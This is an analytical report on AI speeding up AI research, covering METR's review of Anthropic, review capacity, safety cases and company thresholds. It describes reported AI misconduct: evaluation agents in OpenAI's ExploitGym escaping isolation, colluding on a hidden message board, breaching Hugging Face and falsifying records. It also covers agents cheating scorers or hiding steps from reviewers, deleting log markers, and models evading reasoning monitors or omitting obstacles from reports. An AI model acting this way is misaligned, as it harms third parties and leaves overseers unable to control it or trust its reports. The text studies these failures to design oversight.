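| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's published figure with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |

METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Outsiders who can test only released models would therefore have missed part of the acceleration.

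METR offers two interpretations of the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case pooled data from all the companies may represent Anthropic poorly.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, according to a summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

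"80 per cent of the acceleration" is easy to misread as 80 per cent of progress. Let s be the overall speed-up and c the share of the increase that AI caused. If the causes simply add up, the pace without the extra help from AI would have been 1 + (1 − c)(s − 1) times the old one, so

AI's effect on the pace = s / (1 + (1 − c)(s − 1))

With s = 2 and c = 0.8, the pace without AI help would have been 1.2, so that help made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With c still at 0.8, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up gives an effect between about 1.2 and 2.1. If c were 0.5 and s were still 2, the effect would be about 1.3. Staff were already using some AI before October 2025, so the calculation covers only the additional help since then.

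An effect of 1.7 is far below the twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported. Both figures can be roughly right if people use AI for many small tasks that rarely delay the research.

Anthropic staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, and less from AI working fully autonomously. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). However, METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

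METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

The findings showed a larger speed-up than some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Anthropic's own estimate, published with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before the findings, was at least 1.5 times.

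In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

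In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold. An index with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 cannot reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Evidence the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and they did. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

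McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for hiding training methods, but a weaker one for hiding figures such as total headcount or spending on AI agents, which would reveal much less about how to copy the work.

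Despite the redactions, readers can see and dispute the index scores behind the 1.9 figure. But they have very little basis for checking the 80 per cent figure, because that requires knowing what else changed inside Anthropic. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

### Did Anthropic speed up, or catch up?

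METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary later progress look like acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* develops this objection in a comment on the METR study.

On Epoch's original index, the industry's best score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning they write before answering. Nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace of improvement did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's doubling could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, about a year later.

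This explains the timing well and is consistent with the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR partly agrees, since it gives other causes a large role in late 2025. A method that arrived late could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have become the main cause by October 2026.

If the cause was a one-off gain in training methods, the line should steepen once and then stay straight, but if it was a strengthening feedback loop, the line should keep bending upwards. Nostalgebraist sees roughly straight lines before and after the break, although the data are sparse and noisy. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again.

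Another possibility is that much of the gain came from one unusually good family of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI tool to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted well. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than 1.9 times. Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's Opus models, which could explain the jump. The graph has too few models to rule out either version.

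### Easily checked tasks

The index measures tasks with clear answers, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. A model could therefore improve twice as fast on the index while its research judgement improved much more slowly. METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

METR's next study, published two weeks later, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the METR researchers who scored the evaluations considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some other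 abilities kept improving exponentially.

Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, and a loop that improves its own tests would need that skill. The result supports the objection that the index leaves out important work. AI assistance may still help with such work, because an expert may get value from a model's rough ideas even when none of its finished designs is good enough. METR also lists evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so it could be too high or too low.

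### Computing for research

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the compute used for experiments and for running AI agents. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They did not determine how much came from AI.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. A company that runs ten times as many copies of Claude needs more chips. An economist could record the result as a return on computing, while METR could record it as research done by AI, both accurately. It matters for forecasts whether the company could have achieved the same gain without adding chips.

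This also affects what the study implies for the growth models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson, who earlier helped make the case that software improvements could compound, argues that a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, because extra labour evidently helped. That inference depends on the estimate of AI's share of the speedup. If the company was also running many more experiments, the doubled pace is weaker evidence of what labour could do alone.

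Davidson points out that progress has sped up whether or not AI labour is the cause. If it isn't, progress must have become easier in some other way, as it did when reinforcement learning began to work well. More progress for the same research effort would strengthen the third stage. He still thinks later bottlenecks are plausible and an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. He changed his mind more about timing, and now expects AI to automate AI research sooner.

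### When a model cheats on the test

Every measure of how fast AI capabilities are improving depends on test scores that reflect ability, and those scores are ambiguous when models cheat. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates instead of one for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider them robust.

Cheating can produce such a spread. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40.

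| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40 of 100, or 40 per cent | Below 16 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 40 of 80, or 50 per cent | 16 hours |
| As success | 60 of 100, or 60 per cent | Above 16 hours |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out, but none of these is clearly correct. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving it out assumes the model cheats equally on tasks it could and couldn't solve, although it may well cheat more when it is stuck. Rerunning the tests with better safeguards would help, but only against tricks the evaluators already know about.

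Cheating can also make progress appear to accelerate when it has not. Suppose an older model honestly solves 40 per cent of the tasks, and a newer one solves the same 40 per cent and cheats undetected on another 20. The score rises by half, although the newer model solves no more tasks honestly. In a self-improvement loop that rewards high scores, cheating could become more common with each generation, which would increase the error in the measured trend.

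### Better measures

Asking what the company would need to replace AI is more useful than asking how much work AI does. Researchers use "serial labour acceleration" for how much faster the existing staff would have to work to make the same progress without AI, and "parallel labour acceleration" for how many more staff the company would need. The two can differ widely. In the growth model, if duplicated work gives research effort an exponent λ of 0.5, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as many people.

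*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper, proposes metrics that a company could collect from its own records. They include the share of research spending that goes on capital such as computing, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

The share of spending that goes to wages might fall because AI is replacing people, but Whitfill and Wu found that it can also fall because experiments have become more expensive. Time records are less ambiguous. If researchers stop writing code and spend the day choosing experiments, AI has probably removed a bottleneck. If they spend it checking Claude's code, the bottleneck has moved to review. Incidents help show whether people can still supervise research as it gets faster, but they don't measure its speed.

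No company publishes enough data to estimate AI's effect on its own progress. OpenAI has released the most detailed success rates, broken down by month, and Google has released a similar chart for a single period. Naam criticises Anthropic for warning that AI is about to double its pace of progress without publishing anything as detailed. After METR's study, McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis.

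To estimate how much AI speeds up a company's AI development, outside researchers would need to know how fast its computing for experiments, research staff and spending on AI agents grew, along with the scores and completion dates of its unreleased models. METR saw most of this information at Anthropic. With the same figures from several companies, researchers could check whether companies that used more AI sped up more than those that mainly bought more chips.

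## Where a change can be checked, stopped or reversed

A company that develops AI faster also produces more changes that need checking. A self-improvement loop proposes, tests, keeps and runs changes, and developers can add a check at each step. If all the checks fail, developers can use a record of earlier versions to undo a change.

| Step | Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
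| Propose | Limits on what the system can edit | Edits to the evaluator, the logs or the limits themselves | Harmful edits to files it is allowed to change |
| Test | Tests the system cannot alter | Changes that lower the score, and attempts to rewrite the test | Harm that the tests do not measure |
| Keep | Separate approval before a change takes effect | Changes that score well for a bad reason | Harm that the reviewer has no time to find or does not recognise |
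| Run | Monitoring | Failures that appear only in use | Harm that happens before anyone responds |
| Undo | A record of versions | Faults that people discover late | Effects that have already spread outside the system |

A limit on edits works only if software enforces it. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers from its log, against instructions, could not have done so if the logging code had been in a read-only file.

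Approval should apply to one exact version of a change, because otherwise an agent could submit harmless code for review and alter it afterwards. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system in which any edit to approved code cancels the approval, and the evaluator does not score unapproved code.

Some failures appear only when people start using a system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

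Restoring an old version undoes a change only inside the system. If a faulty model has leaked a password or written training data for another model, the leak and the data remain. This data is a particular problem for self-improvement because a model can acquire another model's traits from data that looks harmless. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, and undo the effects.

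### Reviewing 200 changes out of 1,000

Suppose a loop makes 1,000 changes a day, people can review 200 of them, and five are harmful. If the reviewers choose at random, the number of harmful changes they can expect to see is

5 × 200/1,000 = 1

Reviewers see none of the five harmful changes on about one day in three, and all five about once in nine years. These figures are for reviewers who recognise every harmful change on sight, and other reviewers would catch fewer.

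Sorting the changes by risk can help reviewers see many more of the harmful ones. If a sorting program places a share h of the harmful changes among the 200 riskiest, the reviewers see 5h harmful changes a day. A random order gives h = 0.2, so they see one. With a program that achieves h = 0.8, they see four, but they still have to stay alert while reading 196 harmless changes to find them.

The sort relies on harmful changes looking risky. A program can easily give a high rank to any edit that affects passwords, tests or logs, but it may give a low rank to a harmful edit that looks like routine tidying. If people read only the top 200 edits, nobody will read that one. A loop can make this worse without anyone intending it, because routine-looking changes get less scrutiny, so the harmful changes that survive many rounds will increasingly be ones that look routine.

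One remedy is to use part of the review capacity on a random sample. Suppose people review the top 150 changes each day and 50 chosen at random from the other 850, and one harmful change a day falls among those 850. The sample will catch it only 6 per cent of the time, which is poor protection. But over 100 days it should find about six such changes, enough to show that the sort is missing roughly one a day. The company could also slow the loop from 1,000 changes a day to 200 and have people read them all.

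OpenAI sorts its models' activity in a similar way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions and the available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

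### Human review at a company that doubled its output

A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer asks to add to a shared codebase. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

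Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. In their main estimate, which adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues find that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

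The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests (per cent) | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39 | about 21 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19 | about 84 |
| Merged | 91 | 85 |

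For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles about 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from about 39 to about 65, but most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. They read these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair, because engineers would probably have had to undo more code if the company had begun shipping large amounts that were obviously broken.

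These rates are much weaker evidence that review still works. The merge rate could hold steady because the code stayed good, or because the code got worse and the reviewers got more lenient. Reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. They miss defects that engineers repair with new code, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study also doesn't show whether the AI reviewers successfully replaced the human ones or whether human review never prevented many reversals in the first place.

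This matters more for a self-improvement loop than for ordinary software. People soon notice a change that makes customer software crash, but they can miss one that slightly rewards a model for flattery, because it doesn't cause a crash.

AI developers show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Still, human review generally declined as evidence of automation increased.

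### The Hugging Face incident

Testing can cause harm before a developer decides whether to keep a change. In July 2026 OpenAI was using an automated evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the public internet. Some reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

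METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation, and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how this program worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on their search for ready-made solutions.

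Blocking the agents' direct access to the internet didn't isolate them, because they still needed a shared, approved internal service to install software. They used it to leave messages for one another, and flaws in it gave them a route to the internet.

OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and repaired it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

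The agents found a new way round the controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI's monitoring had detected unusual activity well before the attack, but the people responding did not see how serious it was or keep the evaluations stopped. OpenAI has since reversed the default, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

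OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company designed this monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like. The new isolation was also imperfect. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a network misconfiguration.

The incident took place during an evaluation, not a self-improvement loop, but the technical report shows how a loop could make such a failure worse. Some agents had earned rewards during training by getting around the limits of their environment, and this became more common over part of a training run. The internal model behind most of the attack had trained while the message board and internet access were available. A gap in isolation can therefore affect later rounds too, because training may teach the next version to look for similar gaps.

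The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records. In either case, an investigator needs a copy of the records that the agents can't access.

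Both accounts have limits. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact non-public information. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside METR's scope, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

### A safety case before training

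In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies prepare one before starting a reinforcement-learning run to train one of their most capable models.

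A safety case connects a claim to evidence. For example, a company might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. As evidence, it could report that its strongest existing models spent a week trying to escape from the same environment and failed. It would also have to argue that this result still applies to the new model, which may become better at escaping as training goes on. That argument is difficult to make, and writing it down lets other people judge how strong it is.

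Under the proposal, several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be responsible for the safety case and any incident response, and their performance reviews would reflect this. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommended write-once storage for agents' transcripts, which would address falsified records.

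The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development.

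The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the proposal would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice. A veto before training is better than a review after it, because the training environment can be dangerous. But the people with vetoes work for the company that wants to run the training. A safety case could become a formality unless they are willing to use their vetoes or someone outside the company can examine the argument.

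### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Monitoring is easier when a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. The Hugging Face agents often wrote openly in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive the scorer, which helped investigators reconstruct what had happened.

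OpenAI's September proposal says that automated graders should not see this reasoning during training. A grader that penalises plans to cheat may train the model to hide them. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If the grader detects cheating only from the reasoning, both get the same reward.

Under the proposal, the grader would judge only what the model did, while a separate monitor read the reasoning and alerted people. Training would put less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Selection can still bring back some of this pressure. Suppose a loop produces 20 versions of a model and discards every version whose reasoning the monitor flags. The remaining versions will include those that behave well and any that misbehave without revealing it in their reasoning. If this happens every round, the monitor is in effect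 part of the evaluator, even though no grader reads the reasoning.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, which suggests that its newest models are the hardest to monitor.

### Using AI to supervise AI

If people can't review enough changes, companies can have AI systems do more of the checking and safety research. An experiment published in August 2026 by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, of Anthropic and UC Berkeley, is some of the best evidence that this can work. They built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models.

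Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and proposed a training method. It then described the method in a short paper, which the system froze before any results came in. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and a separate evaluator scored it. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

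share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It combined three to five of these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If any share is zero, the whole score is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by solving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

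For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is good evidence for using several different tests.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released model on the same ten problems. This is closer to recursive self-improvement because one Anthropic model helped train another, but the ten known problems cover only part of alignment.

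Twenty-eight human safety researchers also contributed ideas to the experiment, after spending up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in computing and a human researcher $150, so companies have a strong reason to use agents wherever a reliable test exists.

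Monitoring of 1,601 agent runs found cheating in 2.4 per cent, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the code reviewer. The figure includes only detected cheating, so the real rate could be higher.

Many more faulty changes could get through if the worker and the checker make the same mistakes, and in this experiment Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the methods and reviewed the code. Suppose an AI worker produces 50 faulty changes and an AI checker misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, five faulty changes get through. But if 30 of the 50 come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the checker misses all 30, plus two of the other 20, so 32 get through.

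*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors of this kind could defeat automated safety research even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. If people and AI systems both overlook the same systematic error, they could conclude that the next model is safe when it isn't. The ten problems don't test this argument well, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately chose ones that existing benchmarks could measure.

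An AI checker from a different company may share fewer of the worker model's errors, though both models may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar data. File permissions and locked test data don't depend on a model's judgement, so they are useful even when the checker is good. A company can also plant known faults and count how many its checker misses. This measures the checker's error rate, but only for the kinds of fault the company planted.

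## Company thresholds for self-improvement

A company that has to choose between a safety check and a deadline may skip the check. Thresholds let it make part of that decision in advance. The company names a level of AI ability or a rate of progress, chooses tests for it, and says what it will do when the threshold is reached. This works only if the tests show when the threshold has been reached and the company then does what it said it would.

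Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish such a policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.3 in May 2026. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its rules again after the Hugging Face incident. The table gives Anthropic's thresholds as of November 2026 and the other two companies' thresholds from their 2025 versions.

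| Policy | Threshold for ability | Threshold for pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Two years of progress in one, with AI plausibly causing a substantial part |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
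| Google DeepMind | A model could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |

A company can test ability by giving one model a set of tasks. To measure pace, it has to follow many models over months and work out what caused any change. Ability also doesn't always predict pace. A thousand copies of a model that couldn't replace a single researcher might still double the pace by taking over routine work. If the company had no spare chips for experiments, even a model that could replace every researcher might change the pace little.

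The thresholds also require different increases in pace. If a generation of models took 20 weeks to develop in 2024, OpenAI's Critical level requires that time to fall to four weeks. Doubling the pace, which would cut the time to ten weeks, would meet the pace part of Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's example but fall well short of OpenAI's.

### What the companies promise to do

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan. The company aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests for misalignment in its models, and it will describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders review. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans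 to have taken the security and monitoring steps by the time it reaches the threshold.

One part of the plan was for Anthropic to find jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug-bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal concerned classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it does little to stop a model from corrupting Anthropic's own research.

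Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, a model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement requires stronger security controls. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind calls for protecting the model against theft and reviewing the safety case before a public release. For its self-improvement thresholds, it extends that review to large-scale internal use.

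OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already reached the Critical level in another category, cybersecurity. The criteria for that level include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to only a short halt and a release with extra safeguards.

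### GPT-6.2 Astra at High

In July 2026 none of OpenAI's newest models reached the High threshold for self-improvement, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High. This was OpenAI's first external deployment of a model at that level. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach the threshold.

A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. thezvi quotes the one for GPT-6.2 at length, including its five tests of self-improvement:

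| Evaluation | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel that runs faster on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at one task, with limited time and computing |
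| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data and make predictions about unseen examples |

OpenAI uses the first two of the five tests as initial tests and the other three as a second stage. The largest jump thezvi picks out was on NanoGPT, where he describes progress from "not that helpful" to "very helpful". He thinks the tests are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model, but not alone.

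The tests cover much of the work that self-improvement loops already do, such as speeding up kernels and training code. Each test gives the model a defined problem, so none shows whether the model can decide which problem to spend a month of computing on. This gap matters less for the High threshold, which describes a good assistant, than it would for Critical.

The gap between Astra and Sol is harder to interpret because the two models score almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but thezvi notes substantial differences on other tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, so a research group could run Sol about five times on similar tasks for the price of running Astra once. OpenAI rates each model separately, so many cheap models could together speed up its research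 without any of them reaching High.

The first scenario in OpenAI's threat model for self-improvement is corrupted research, in which a model might alter evaluation code, write unsuitable training data, add security flaws to research software or mislead people about an experiment. Each change could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. But a change that got past automated checks and human reviewers could weaken the research and safety measures that later models rely on. In the second scenario, a research agent gets hold of passwords or model weights and runs without authorisation.

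OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightening containment of its internal training and evaluation. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) also reports wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. Monitoring and containment are closer to the threat model than the filters, which address misuse by customers.

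The system card gives some reasons to doubt that the monitoring will be enough. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Such omissions may just be careless, but misleading reports about experiments are one of the dangers in OpenAI's threat model. On most other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The blogger calls the safeguards "not nothing" but doubts they would be enough when it matters most.

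The rating's timing is also awkward because OpenAI announced it at the public release, after its researchers had already been using the model internally. A model speeds up OpenAI's research when those researchers use it. "First externally deployed" also leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier.

### METR's objections to Anthropic's February report

OpenAI could still base its rating on test scores, but Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests by February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, crossing that threshold required the company to explain the main risks from misaligned models and how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming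 harder and more subjective.

Anthropic's risk report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, claimed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. METR published two versions of its review and recommends the original because the second takes account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make.

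The second version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, explains the problems with the survey in detail. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. This answer covered both a 1 per cent chance and a 49 per cent chance, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

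Five of the 16 people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

Following up only on the high answers can bias a survey downward even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose six people misread a question, and three overestimate the model as a result while three underestimate it. Going back only to those who overestimated it leaves the low answers uncorrected. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Respondents could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the threshold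 in or out, which may have encouraged lower answers.

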